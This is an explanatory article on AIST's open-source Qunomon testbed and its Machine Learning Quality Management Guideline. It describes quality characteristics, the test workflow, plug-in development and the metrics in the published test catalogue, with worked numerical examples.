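# Qunomon, AIST's open-source testbed for assessing machine learning quality

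## What Qunomon is for and the guideline behind it

Qunomon is free software for checking the quality of machine learning models and their datasets. It runs tests, compares the measured values with limits set by the user, and writes a report. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body in Japan, develops it. The name combines "quality" and "gnomon", the part of a sundial that casts the shadow. The project's home page, AIST's *Qunomon*, describes it as an open testbed, meaning software that gathers testing tools in one environment and records their results.

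The tests are plug-ins that AIST calls AITs, short for AI system test packages. Each AIT contains one test program and its description, and runs in its own container, an isolated software environment that includes the libraries the program needs. Anyone with a new testing method can package it as an AIT.

Users decide which properties to test by consulting a separate document, AIST's Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline ("the Guideline"). Qunomon's reports follow the Guideline's list of properties, so the tool makes little sense without it. The first edition appeared in June 2020. The fourth, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), came out in Japanese in December 2023. As of August 2026, AIST's publication page, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, still listed the English version of that edition as "to be published".

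### Why ordinary testing falls short

Conventional software testing starts from a specification. In *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて* (2022), the AIST researchers Konishi (小西), Oiwa (大岩) and Seo (妹尾) describe how people usually refine the specification step by step until every detail is clear, then test the software against it, working back from the details to the whole. Machine learning is attractive for exactly the jobs where nobody can write such a specification. The developer instead supplies many examples, and a training program derives the behaviour from them. The parts of the product built this way have no specification to test against.

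The project's leader, 大岩 (2022), describes further problems in *機械学習品質マネジメントプロジェクトのご紹介*. A model can train on a known hazard and still misjudge it. Since developers cannot see the structure of what the model has learned, they cannot show that their tests covered everything. A correction in one place may also have unknown effects in another.

A programmer who writes rules by hand has to consider conditions such as rain or darkness while writing them. Training a model removes that step, and AIST warns that a condition overlooked at the start may then go unnoticed through data collection, training and most testing, and be discovered only in the final system test or in service. The surroundings can also change after release, and an update meant to improve the model can make it worse.

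If a product causes an accident, the maker may be unable to show that its quality work was adequate, and 小西 and colleagues see a risk of excessive product liability. 大岩 notes that buyers cannot tell a carefully built system from a cheap one, and that the parties to a contract cannot separate a defect from a request for something new, so maintenance never ends. In material from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), one industrial plant owner would entrust only non-critical facilities to AI because nobody had sufficiently assessed its reliability, but added that unimportant facilities might not need inspection in the first place.

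### From a quality goal to something measurable

The Guideline splits quality into three layers. "Quality in use" is what the whole system should provide to the people who use it. "External quality" is what the system requires of its machine learning component. "Internal quality" consists of properties of the component that developers can measure or assess while they build it. In one of AIST's examples, the quality in use of a self-driving car is that it does not hit obstacles in the conditions it can drive in. This requires its object recognition module to identify objects correctly in all expected weather and at all expected times of day, which is an external quality. One internal quality behind it is how completely the training data covers those situations.

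A team works down the layers, first considering what users need, then designing the product and deciding what the learned component must contribute. It then sets a required level for each external quality, looks up the corresponding requirements for the internal qualities, and checks them one at a time. AIST does not assume that external qualities can be measured directly, so teams mostly measure the internal ones, and Qunomon provides tests for doing so.

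The fourth edition has five external qualities:

- Risk avoidance, or safety, has seven levels: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The level depends on how bad the harm could be and whether a person could step in to prevent it.
- AI performance has three levels. The top one applies when the product cannot do without a certain accuracy, or when a contract makes that accuracy a condition of acceptance.
- Fairness has three levels. The top one applies, for instance, when a law already demands equal treatment.
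- Privacy also has three levels, according to the protection that personal data needs.
- AI security, which concerns attacks that work through the trained model, has no levels of its own. Developers carry out a risk assessment guided by how strict the other four requirements are.

These goals can conflict. Training on many dangerous cases to improve safety may lower accuracy on other cases, and AIST expects the team to decide which goals take priority. If conventional software of proven quality monitors the model and corrects its bad outputs, the level required of the model drops by one.

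The level below the external qualities has 14 internal quality characteristics in five groups. Each appears on Qunomon's screens as a "quality dimension". The English names here are AIST's, except those for D-2 and E-0, which are translations.

| Group | Characteristic | What developers check |
|---|---|---|
| A. Quality structure and dataset design | A-0 Sufficiency of problem analysis | They understand the causes behind possible failures, such as weather or social inequality |
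| | A-1 Sufficiency of problem domain analysis | The analysis covers every expected situation of use |
| | A-2 Coverage of distinguished problem cases | The data plan covers the situations that matter with a workable number of cases |
| B. Dataset | B-1 Coverage of dataset | Each case has enough data, without gaps |
| | B-2 Uniformity of datasets | Cases occur in the data about as often as in real input |
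| | B-3 Adequacy of data | Each item is accurate, recent enough, free of tampering and properly labelled |
| | B-4 External-quality-dependent adequacy of datasets | The data meets the extra demands of one goal, such as fairness |
| C. Model | C-1 Correctness of the trained model | The model responds as expected to inputs in the datasets |
| | C-2 Stability of the trained model | The model responds as expected to inputs outside them |
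| | C-3 External-quality-dependent adequacy of the trained model | The model meets the extra demands of one goal |
| D. Software | D-1 Reliability of underlying software system | The training and prediction programs work correctly within their memory and time limits |
| | D-2 Other reliability of the program | The software deals with problems that data and model management cannot, notably in security |
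| E. Operation | E-0 Continuous monitoring and recording in operation | Operators keep records of how the system behaves in use |
| | E-1 Maintainability of quality during operation | Quality holds up as conditions change and after updates |

Older accounts list fewer characteristics. The second edition, published in English as AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), had nine. The fourth edition added A-0, B-4, C-3, D-2 and E-0.

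Suppose a slow delivery cart reads traffic signals in Tokyo, a person walks beside it and can stop it, and the worst injury anyone expects is minor. In AIST's table, a minor injury that human monitoring can avert corresponds to level 0.2 for risk avoidance. That level requires at least the second of three grades of work on problem analysis, data design, dataset coverage and model stability.

The team first lists the conditions that the cart will meet. AIST's sketch for a signal reader, which it says is incomplete, has three colours, two times of day and six kinds of weather, which makes 36 combinations. A team could perhaps collect images for all of them, but other systems have far more combinations. AIST's sketch for a shop's sales forecast has 1,400 with only five attributes, and real projects often have between 10,000 and a million. For the most important risks, the second grade therefore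 requires pair-wise coverage, in which the team combines the risky condition with each value of every other attribute, one at a time. If the risk is snow, there are five cases (snow with a green, a yellow or a red signal, snow by day and snow by night), and a single image can count towards two of them.

The images in each case can now be counted. One plug-in in AIST's *List of published AITs* similarly counts the records for each combination of attributes.

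It is harder to decide how many images are enough. AIST supposes that Tokyo has snow on one or two days a year, so a dataset that mirrors real conditions would contain hardly any snow images. To make the cart safe, the team may need to include far more. For the sales forecast, giving snowy days extra weight could be a mistake, because it may worsen predictions for all other days and reduce average profit. Coverage (B-1) and uniformity (B-2) can therefore conflict, and the team has to choose between them based on which external quality matters most. Achieving both can require an impractically large dataset. If an event occurs once in a million records and training needs 100 examples of it, an unbiased dataset would need 100 million records.

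For stability, developers at the first grade record how well the model performs when noise is added to the test data. The second grade adds tests with adversarial data, meaning inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. The third requires a guarantee about data outside the datasets, and AIST acknowledged in 2023 that the techniques for this were still at the research stage.

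The scheme is most complete when the stakes are moderate. If a mistake by the cart could kill someone, the team would first have to apply IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, or its industry equivalent, and carry the resulting level over to the scheme. AIST has deferred the additional requirements on most internal characteristics for risk avoidance at level 2 and above. At levels 3 and 4, it sets no criteria for the learned component and advises developers to reconsider the design of the whole system.

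The Guideline is voluntary and has no binding force in relation to law or official guidance. Even the provisions that AIST labels "normative" apply only to companies that choose to adopt it. AIST hopes that certifiers and standards bodies will one day use it as a technical starting point.

### What the Guideline leaves to the developer

A team that adopts the Guideline knows what to check but still has to work out how. 小西 and colleagues explain that the document deliberately omits detailed methods because the right method depends on the type of machine learning and its use, and because the techniques keep improving. For correctness, for example, developers must decide in advance how many wrong judgements they will tolerate and must record the rule, but the Guideline doesn't provide a limit or a program to count the errors.

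Companies have found this difficult. 妹尾 (2024), in *AI品質マネジメントのエコシステム*, reports that they ask how best to do it, how far they have to go, and where the manual is. AIST's response includes a companion publication, the *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management*, which has worked examples and assessment sheets for planning and recording the work.

Qunomon handles the testing itself, using programs provided by AITs. The user enters thresholds as acceptance criteria, and a test passes only if its results meet all of them, as AIST's *Execution of quality assessment* specifies. Qunomon then generates a report, which AIST intends as a basis for discussion between quality evaluators and developers. A shared environment also helps because teams seldom know beforehand which combination of checks will suit their system. 小西 and colleagues expect a good deal of trial and error and present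 Qunomon as support for it.

The user chooses the threshold. Qunomon can report that a dataset contains 200 images of red signals in snow and that this exceeds a minimum of 150, but the cart's developers must still use trials or past experience to justify why 150 should be enough.

AIST also planned AITHub, an online service where anyone can register, search for and obtain AITs, to get better tests to the people who need them. AIST reasons that methods for evaluating machine learning are still immature, so spreading good new ones will raise the general standard of work on quality.

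### The project behind the tool

The Guideline and Qunomon come from the same project, which AIST began in 2018 with funding from Japan's New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO). A year of preliminary research was followed by a longer phase of practical trials, planned for fiscal years 2019 to 2023. National advantage was one of the motives. 小西 and colleagues write that Japan would struggle to compete with the United States and China in developing AI, but that it has a tradition of quality management and a chance to lead in that field.

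A committee of outside experts has guided the work since September 2018. By 2022 it included members from 12 private companies, the National Institute of Informatics and Tokyo University of Science, with NEDO and the economy ministry among the observers. 妹尾 describes five task forces under the committee. One wrote the Guideline and worked on international standards, and another built Qunomon and the AITs. A third ran trials and compiled the reference material, a fourth developed evaluation methods, and the last considered how to put the results to use in society. The trials showed which tests developers lacked, the evaluation researchers supplied techniques, and the Qunomon group turned these into AITs for use in the trials.

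## How an assessment runs, from registered files to a report

Qunomon runs on the user's own computer. According to Qunomon's *Introduction*, the user starts it with a single command in Docker, the software that manages its containers, and opens it in a web browser at a local address. In this web application, the user registers files, defines tests, reads the results and produces the report.

Running a test in Qunomon requires a guideline and at least one AIT. Qunomon comes with default guidelines and some AITs, and users can add their own. According to Qunomon's *Preparation*, users add a guideline by editing a sample on the screen and registering it, and add an AIT by uploading a zip file.

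### Describing what to test

Suppose the team building the delivery cart wants to test its traffic signal reader. The team first creates an MLComponent, Qunomon's record of the thing under assessment. An MLComponent usually covers one independent machine learning function, with its models and datasets. If the cart also had a learned pedestrian detector, that would be a separate MLComponent.

The form has fields for a name, a description and the problem domain, such as the task or industry. The team also chooses a guideline, which determines the quality characteristics under which it can later file tests. If the guideline has different characteristics for different scopes of application, the team also selects a scope.

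Next, the team registers each model or dataset as an inventory, with a name, a file path, a data type and a format. The data type must be one that the AIT accepts as input, so it helps to have a test in mind by this point. Qunomon's *Terminology* specifies that an AIT can take several inventories, each holding one type of input. A test of the signal reader would need at least the trained model and a set of labelled images.

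AIST notes that the file path must lead to a file on the same file system as Qunomon. If the team keeps its images in cloud storage or on another department's server, it has to make them available on the machine that runs Qunomon, which can be awkward with a large dataset. But it doesn't have to upload confidential images to an outside testing service.

The team can now write a TestDescription, the smallest unit of testing in Qunomon. On the first page of the form, the team names the test, picks an installed AIT and selects the quality characteristic the test addresses. For the signal reader, it could use an AIT that AIST has published for classification models built with PyTorch, a common machine learning library. This AIT calculates accuracy, average precision and balanced accuracy. The team would probably file the test under "correctness of the trained model".

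The second page lists every measure the AIT produces, and the team sets an acceptance criterion for each. AIST advises users to base these criteria on the guideline, other documents, the requirements for the component and the nature of the task. The team also fills in the AIT's parameters and selects the inventories to test. It can register any forgotten files from this page.

### Running the test

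The team selects the TestDescription and presses "Run test". Qunomon then uses Airflow, an open-source job manager, to start the AIT in its container, according to Qunomon's *What is AIT?*.

After the run, the TestDescription has one of three statuses:

- OK: the results meet every acceptance criterion.
- NG (short for "no good"): the results fail to meet at least one criterion.
- ERR: an error occurred during the run, and there is no result.

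The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. The team tests the signal reader on 1,000 images, of which 450 show red signals, 450 green and 100 yellow. The model gets 440 of the red, 440 of the green and 50 of the yellow right, or 930 in total, for an accuracy of 0.93. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for the three colours, so yellow counts as much as red or green despite having fewer images. The rates are about 0.98, 0.98 and 0.50, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.82. In this example, average precision meets its limit throughout.

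| Minimum accuracy | Minimum balanced accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | OK |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | NG |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | NG |

The model and the images are the same in all three rows. The model passes with a minimum accuracy of 0.90 and fails with 0.95. In the last row, its accuracy is high enough, but it fails the stricter limit on balanced accuracy because it misreads half the yellow signals, a serious weakness. A model that narrowly misses one limit gets the same NG as a model that misses all of them by a wide margin.

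An ERR, by contrast, is no evidence about the model's quality. The AIT may contain a bug, the input may have the wrong format, or the computer may have run short of resources. Qunomon's *Integration test*, a guide for people who write AITs, lists other common causes, including wrong parameters and a container missing a library the program needs. The user can look for the cause on the test's detail screen, in Qunomon's log files or in Airflow's record of the job.

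### Reading and comparing results

The detail screen shows the values, images and graphs that the AIT produced. The user can preview and download them, and marks the ones to include in the final report. AIST also tells users to write an opinion on the result after looking at it. For the signal reader, the user could explain here that it has trouble with yellow signals, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

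Suppose the team retrains the model with more images of yellow signals. The team registers the new model as another inventory and copies the existing TestDescription. The copy opens as a form with the same fields as a new test, so the team can replace the old model with the new one and keep everything else. AIST suggests copying a TestDescription to rerun a failed test or to apply one test to several inventories.

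Once the copy has run, Qunomon displays its relationship to the original. The user can select the two TestDescriptions and press "Compare" to see their results side by side. AIST recommends this for comparing versions of a model, or models with different architectures. The function works only for TestDescriptions linked as original and copy, so it can't compare a test with another that was set up from scratch.

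In the same invented example, the new model gets 416 red, 416 green and 88 yellow signals right. Its accuracy falls slightly, to 0.92, but its balanced accuracy rises to 0.91. With both limits at 0.90, the old model gets NG and the new one gets OK. If the team had set a limit only on accuracy, the old model would have looked marginally better. The side-by-side view shows the gain on one measure and the loss on the other, which the statuses alone don't show.

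The comparison is easy to interpret only if nothing but the model has changed. If the user also changes the test images or parameters, they can't tell which change caused the difference.

### Producing the report

To make a report, the user selects the TestDescriptions to include, presses "Download Report" and chooses a template. Qunomon then shows a preview. After reviewing it, the user writes a general comment in the "Report Opinion" box and presses "Create", and the browser downloads the report as a PDF.

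The template arranges the results under the quality characteristics of the chosen guideline. Qunomon includes a template for AIST's Guideline, but users can supply others, so a company could organise a report around an industry standard or its internal rules. Once the company registers that document as a guideline, Qunomon can generate a template from it.

Users who want more control over the layout can write a template by hand. Templates use Jinja, a system that fills placeholders in a page with data. AIST advises authors to copy and edit the example that comes with Qunomon, then compress the folder and upload it. Users can also produce a report without a template, though AIST warns that the result may not be well structured.

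A new template changes how the report presents the results, but it adds no tests. If a company's standard includes a property that no installed AIT measures, someone has to find or write an AIT for it.

### What the user decides

Qunomon applies the pass rule automatically, but what a pass means depends on the user, who picks the tests, the quality characteristic for each, the limits, and the results that go into the report. Some tests also rely on human judgement. For example, one of AIST's published AITs uses a checklist to examine whether a dataset meets the Guideline's requirement for sufficient analysis of the problem domain.

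The main argument for letting users set the limits is that requirements differ between products. In the 2022 edition of its reference guide, AIST points out that accuracy gives false alarms and misses equal weight. A model with 99% accuracy can therefore be excellent or terrible, depending on the problem. If one metal casting in a hundred has a defect, a program that passes every casting is 99% accurate but misses every defect.

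AIST's guide works through a fictional system for inspecting castings. The manufacturer ships bad products if the system misses too many defects, but rejecting too many good castings lowers output or forces people to check the system's decisions, which defeats the purpose of automating the job. Sensible limits on these two errors depend on what each costs the manufacturer, which AIST could not build into Qunomon in advance. In this example, the developers choose their measures beforehand but let the thresholds change with other factors.

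Another fictional example in the guide is about a self-driving car on foggy residential streets. AIST's researchers set a minimum of 60% for detecting each type of object except trains and trucks, which they left out because they aren't allowed in residential areas.

They would also accept a result above 60% for "almost all" of the remaining types. This is hard to express in Qunomon if each type has its own criterion, because a single miss produces NG. The team would need an AIT that reports how many types exceed 60%. It could then decide how many count as "almost all" and set that number as the minimum.

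This freedom means a report can look complete when the team has tested very little. A team could run one easy test for each quality characteristic and get a report with an OK under every heading. It could also file a test under the wrong heading. If the cart's developers filed their accuracy test under stability, the report would appear to show that the model copes with unfamiliar input, which they had never tested.

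There can also be too little data for a reliable result. The dataset for AIST's driving example had only 27 images of foggy residential streets. On these, the model scored 100% for traffic signs, 57.61% for cars and zero for every other type of object. AIST dismissed the figures because there were too few images to measure accuracy properly, but a TestDescription whose only requirement was 60% for traffic signs would have returned OK.

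Users can also be selective about which attempts they report. Suppose the signal reader fails a test with a minimum accuracy of 0.95. The team could copy the TestDescription, lower the minimum to 0.90, run the copy and include only the second test in the report. They might have a good reason, such as the first minimum being higher than the cart required. But someone who receives only the PDF would not see the failed test, so they could not ask about it.

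Qunomon partly protects the history of an assessment. According to Qunomon's *Delete*, users cannot uninstall an AIT while any TestDescription refers to it, so that others can reproduce and trace the results. Users also cannot delete an MLComponent that contains tests or inventories. But they can delete a TestDescription, even one that failed, by clicking an icon. To install a corrected version of an AIT, they must first delete every TestDescription that uses the old version and then uninstall that version.

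AIST's Guideline sets a higher standard of record-keeping, under which teams should record their attempts to meet the requirements along with the results. To follow it, the cart's developers would have to keep the failed test, or at least a note of it, and explain in the written opinion why they lowered the limit.

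## How the test plug-ins are built and what they measure

An AIT consists of a Python test program and a manifest, a machine-readable file that lists the AIT's name, inputs, parameters, outputs and the quality characteristic it relates to. The developer packages both in a Docker image, which Docker runs as a container. Users can then find and run the test without knowing how its code works.

Each AIT in Qunomon has its own container, so two tests can use different versions of the same library. For example, AIST's sample AIT uses version 2.0.3 of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, while an older AIT might work only with version 1. An ordinary Python installation holds one version of pandas at a time, so installing the version for one test would break the other.

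Each AIT needs different software, so Qunomon's tutorial tells developers to delete the old development image before switching to another AIT.

### From template to plug-in

AIST provides a template with the standard folders, the instructions for building the image and the scripts for testing and packaging. Developers copy it from GitHub or create a new project with a command-line tool, ait-cli. AIST recommends a name that describes the test, such as "eval_dataset_image_brightness_kld", which evaluates a dataset of images by comparing brightness. Names begin with "alyz" for tests that analyse something and "generate" for AITs that produce input for other AITs.

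Before building an AIT, the developer should decide what to measure and which quality characteristic it relates to. In Qunomon's *Experimentation within Jupyter Lab*, AIST recommends one numerical quality measure per AIT. AIST doesn't always follow this advice itself. Its AIT that tested the cart's signal reader, for example, calculates three measures.

The developer experiments in JupyterLab, a browser-based programming environment, and then moves the code into a prepared notebook. The notebook has 12 areas. Five contain fixed code, and the developer fills in the other seven: the required libraries, the imports, the manifest, the test input, the functions, the main program and the licence details. Running the notebook generates the manifest and converts the test into an ordinary Python file for Qunomon to use.

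AIST advises developers to state the exact version of every library, because a later update could break the AIT when someone builds its container.

### The iris example

The template comes with a small example, which AIST explains in Qunomon's *AIT development*. It uses the iris dataset, a standard teaching dataset of measurements from 150 flowers of three species. The input is a CSV file (a plain-text table), listed in the manifest as "iris_data". The parameter "mean_column_name" selects one of four columns: sepal length, sepal width, petal length or petal width.

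The AIT produces three outputs, each from its own function. The developer connects a function to the manifest with a Python decorator, a label on the line above the function. The decorator for the function that calculates the mean is `@measures(ait_output, 'mean')`. When the function returns a number, AIST's software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code, records it in the output file under the name "mean".

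| Function | Label | Entry in the manifest | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| calc_mean | @measures | "mean", a single decimal number of at least 0 | The mean of the chosen column |
| save_pair_plot | @resources | "pairplot", a picture | Scatter plots of the measurements, coloured by species |
| move_log | @downloads | "Log" | A record of the run |

The name in each label must match the name in the manifest. If the developer changed "mean" to "average" in only one place, the SDK could not connect the two. For pictures and downloads, the SDK gives the function a file path, and the function saves its output there. The main function has another label, `@ait_main`, which times the run and writes the output file, according to Qunomon's *ait_sdk.develop package*.

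Inputs also have names. The main program looks up "iris_data" and gets the path to whichever file the user has registered, so the same AIT can test another CSV file without code changes.

The plot is useful because the mean alone can mislead. In the standard iris data, the mean petal width is about 1.2 cm, which could seem typical, but the means for the three species are about 0.2, 1.3 and 2.0 cm.

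The manifest also includes a web link to a quality characteristic in the Guideline. In the iris example, the link leads to the third edition's A-2, whose Japanese name means "sufficiency of data design". The link records the developer's view of what the test is for, but the user still chooses the heading when setting up a TestDescription.

The iris example is a poor match for A-2, since the mean of one column cannot show whether a team planned its data to cover the situations that matter. The manifest also wrongly describes the test as "iris classification accuracy", although the program never runs a classifier. These mistakes are harmless in a sample, but a developer could make them in a real AIT. According to Qunomon's *ait_sdk.common.files package*, the SDK checks that the manifest has all its required fields in the right format. It cannot check whether the manifest correctly describes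 what the test measures. AIST recommends including the formula for each measure in the description, which would help users judge this for themselves.

### Testing, packaging and publishing

The developer first tests the AIT without Qunomon. In the iris example in Qunomon's *Unit test*, the developer puts a CSV file in a test folder, sets the column to petal width, runs the notebook and then runs two scripts. The developer then checks the input file, output file and log. These settings apply only to the local test.

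Next, the developer packages the AIT. If it needs something that the SDK does not install, such as a compiler, the developer adds it to the instructions for building the container. One Qunomon script lists the licences of third-party software, though AIST warns that the script is imperfect and that developers must check the list themselves. Another compresses the AIT into a zip file without the test data and results, so a company that shares an AIT does not give away confidential test data.

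The developer uploads the zip file to Qunomon and runs the AIT through a TestDescription, as a user would. This integration test can reveal faults that the local test missed, such as a library that was in the development environment but is missing from the AIT's container.

A company can keep an AIT for its own use or release it on GitHub or AITHub, which AIST created for sharing AITs. AIST warns developers who copy its public GitHub template to check whether their copy is also public.

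### The catalogue of tests

As of March 2026, AIST listed 24 published AITs. They fall into six groups by what they examine:

| What they examine | AITs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage and balance | 7 | Counts of attribute combinations; differences between training and test data |
| Image similarity | 2 | Brightness, contrast and exposure |
| Model accuracy | 4 | Classification, object detection and numerical prediction |
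| Robustness and unusual inputs | 5 | Adversarial images; samples with abnormal "noise scores" |
| Development process | 1 | Checklist on analysis of the problem domain |
| Language-model output | 5 | BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR, perplexity and ROUGE |

A copy of the catalogue from September 2025 listed only 12 AITs, none of them for language models. All 12 are also in the later copy.

Qunomon's older, undated *List of preinstalled AITs* has 15 tests that came with the software. Six of them are also among the 24 in the newer catalogue, which has close substitutes for some of the others. For example, an AIT that compared only the brightness of images was replaced by one that also compares contrast and exposure. The older list also had tests for pairwise coverage, the naturalness of images and the influence of each column on a prediction.

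It also had a fairness test for datasets. The user names a protected attribute, such as gender, and the AIT compares the average outcome for each group. If a dataset of past loan decisions has approval rates of 60% for men and 45% for women, the difference is 15 percentage points. AIST treats a difference closer to zero as fairer. But the test uses only the data, so it does not measure how a model trained on that data would affect each group.

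None of the 24 newer AITs has fairness as its stated purpose, even though fairness is one of the Guideline's five external qualities. The two lists serve different purposes, so AIST may not have withdrawn the older fairness test, but a user who looked only at the newer list would not find it. The newer list mostly covers datasets and models, and has no test for the Guideline's characteristics on software reliability or quality during operation.

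The AIT for the development process is only as reliable as the answers people give on its checklist, a CSV file provided by AIST.

### Coverage and balance

Pairwise coverage is the number of value pairs that appear in a dataset divided by the number that could occur. Suppose the team with the delivery cart labels each image of a traffic signal by time (day or night), weather (clear or snow) and colour (red or green). There are three ways to choose two of these attributes, and each choice has four combinations of values, so 12 pairs could occur.

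Suppose the team has three images:

- a red signal on a clear day
- a green signal on a snowy day
- a green signal on a clear night

Each image contains three pairs, and none repeats, so the dataset covers 9 of the 12 pairs, or 75%. The missing pairs are night with snow, night with red, and snow with red. One image of a red signal on a snowy night would supply all three and raise coverage to 100%.

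The dataset would still have only four images, and four of the eight possible combinations of the three attributes would be missing, including a red signal on a snowy day. Pairwise coverage doesn't measure how many examples each pair has, so a perfect score doesn't mean there is enough data to train a model. It also can't detect the absence of a condition that nobody labelled, such as fog.

The newer catalogue has a related AIT for "set difference combinatorial coverage", which compares the combinations in the training data with those in the test data. The usual definition is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other. If the test images contain 20 combinations and 4 of them never occur in the training images, the difference is 20%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also studying such measures, and its *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled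 Systems* describes using combinatorial coverage to check data throughout the life of an AI system.

Another AIT tests whether the labels in a table are independent of the other attributes. Suppose the cart's team has 100 images, 50 of red signals and 50 of green, and half of all the images were taken at night. If colour and time were unrelated, the team would expect about 25 images in each of the four combinations. If 45 of the red signals were photographed at night and 45 of the green ones by day, the other two combinations would have 5 images each. A model could do well on these images by treating darkness as a sign of a red signal. The AIT's statistic, chi-squared, takes the squared difference between the actual and expected counts for each combination, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. Here it is 4 × 20² / 25, or 64, whereas a dataset with 25 images in every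 combination would score 0.

One AIT checks how evenly the data is spread. It finds the area covered by the densest part of the data, then tracks how this area grows as more of the data is included. In evenly spread data, the area grows in proportion to the share of data included, while in clustered data a small area contains most of the data. For images, the AIT uses the size and position of objects and the average brightness.

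### Image similarity

The AIT that compares brightness, contrast and exposure uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For two distributions P and Q, the formula is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of P and Q in category i, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose half of the cart's training images are dark and half are bright, while 90% of its test images are dark and 10% are bright. The distributions are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). The divergence of the training images from the test images is:

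0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51

The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. In the other direction, the calculation is:

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the acceptance criterion were a maximum of 0.4, the same two sets of images would pass in one direction and fail in the other. A user needs to know which direction an AIT uses, but AIST's short description in the catalogue doesn't specify it. The result also depends on how the program divides brightness into categories. If a category is empty in Q but not in P, the formula gives infinity unless the program adjusts for this.

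AIST interprets a value near zero as a sign that the two groups of images have the same features, but this applies only to the features used in the calculation. A value near zero does not establish that the images have similar content, because photographs of traffic signals and photographs of cows could have identical distributions of brightness, contrast and exposure, and therefore a divergence of zero.

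The other image-similarity AIT uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a small set of numbers. After the network learns from the training images, the AIT compares their features with those of the evaluation images. This can capture more than brightness, but the result depends on which features the network has learned.

### Accuracy and robustness

Some accuracy AITs test models that predict a quantity, such as a shop's sales. One of these calculates the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight. If four forecasts are wrong by 1, 1, 1 and 5 units, the MAE is 2 and the RMSE is about 2.6. If all four are wrong by 2 units, both measures are 2. A shop that can cope with small errors but not with an occasional large one should therefore set a limit on RMSE.

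Another AIT splits a dataset at random and calculates a classifier's accuracy on each part. AIST takes similar results as a sign that the model performs consistently across the dataset. A single accuracy figure can still mislead, because accuracy also depends on which data the model was trained on. In an experiment AIST reported in 2022, researchers trained the same type of network on 60 different sets of 1,000 images and tested each version on the same 600,000 images. Accuracy ranged from about 30% to 42%, with an average of 38.5%. The AIT can't detect this variation because it tests only one trained model. To measure it, a team would have to train the model several times on different data.

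The robustness AITs make small changes to the input and measure the effect. One tests YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images, and calculates how much the model's accuracy falls and how many more objects it misses as the changes grow. This AIT limits the changes by their L∞ size, which is the largest change to any pixel value, and by their L2 size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes 100 pixel values by 0.01 each, the L∞ size is 0.01 and the L2 size is 0.1. Changing one value by 0.1 gives the same L2 size but an L∞ size ten times larger.

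A good result means that the model withstood the attacks in the test, but a different attack might still succeed. A stronger measure is the maximum safe radius, the largest change to an input for which the model's answer is guaranteed to stay correct. AIST found in 2022 that calculating it took a great deal of computation, although researchers were developing faster approximations.

The catalogue also has an AIT for "surprise adequacy", which examines how a model's neurons respond to each input. An input is generally surprising if the response differs greatly from the responses to the training data. This can help a team find cases to investigate, but a model may still handle a surprising input correctly or make a mistake on a familiar-looking one.

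### Language-model output

Four of the five language-model AITs use scores that compare the model's text with a reference text, usually written by a person. BLEU measures how much of the model's wording appears in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. METEOR can also match synonyms and different forms of a word, and CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases. The AITs use METEOR for translations, ROUGE for summaries, and BLEU and CIDEr for answers to questions.

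These scores can be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. Suppose the reference is "The cart must stop at a red signal." One model writes, "The cart must not stop at a red signal." This is dangerously wrong, but its simplest ROUGE score is 100% because it contains all eight words of the reference. Another model correctly writes, "Wait when the light is red," but scores 25% because it shares only "the" and "red" with the reference. The wrong answer also does better on scores based on pairs of neighbouring words, because it contains six of the reference's seven pairs and the correct answer contains none.

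Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. If the model gives every correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A false sentence can have a low perplexity if its wording is common. None of the five scores can therefore establish that a model's answers are true or safe. A team that needs evidence of either would have to find or build another AIT.

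## Releases, maintenance and adoption

NEDO, which funded the research behind Qunomon, expected AIST to release the software in two stages. NEDO's *事業原簿* (2025), a record of the wider programme prepared for its final evaluation, describes the plan. AIST was to open the basic parts of the testbed to researchers by the midpoint, in fiscal 2022. It was then to add the functions those researchers turned out to need, along with measurement techniques from the rest of the project, and publish a finished version.

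NEDO reports that AIST formally released Qunomon and met the project's targets on schedule, but gives no dates. Funding for this part of the programme ended with fiscal 2023, so an on-schedule final release would have come by March 2024. This is consistent with *AIQMI（AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ）の創設について* (妹尾, 2024), which listed the development and release of Qunomon among AIST's achievements in July 2024.

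The first public release of the code is harder to date. AIST's researchers were writing about Qunomon in 2022, but that doesn't establish when outsiders could first download it. If AIST kept to NEDO's timetable, researchers had the basic parts by March 2023.

As of April 2025, Qunomon's home page offered a free download without a version number or release date, so two teams could both write "tested with Qunomon" when they had used different versions. GitHub, which hosts the code, gives every change an identifier that a team can record when documenting an assessment.

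NEDO calls Qunomon open-source software without naming the licence. AIST invites users to modify its published AITs and describes them as "copyright-free", which probably means "free to reuse". A company that wanted to sell a product containing an AIT would have to check the licence terms for the AIT and for each library it uses. Running Qunomon may also cost money, because Docker Desktop, the usual way to run Docker on Windows or a Mac, requires a paid subscription at larger companies.

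NEDO spent 828 million yen over four years on the research that produced Qunomon, the Guideline, the reference guide and new evaluation methods. It gives no separate figure for the software. The whole programme cost 13.85 billion yen, according to NEDO's documents, and covered 19 research themes, including skateboarding robots and crystal growth.

### The move to a new GitHub account

AIST used to keep Qunomon under "aistairc", the GitHub account of its Artificial Intelligence Research Center. There is now a separate "qunomon" account, but it is unclear whether the project moved there or someone copied it.

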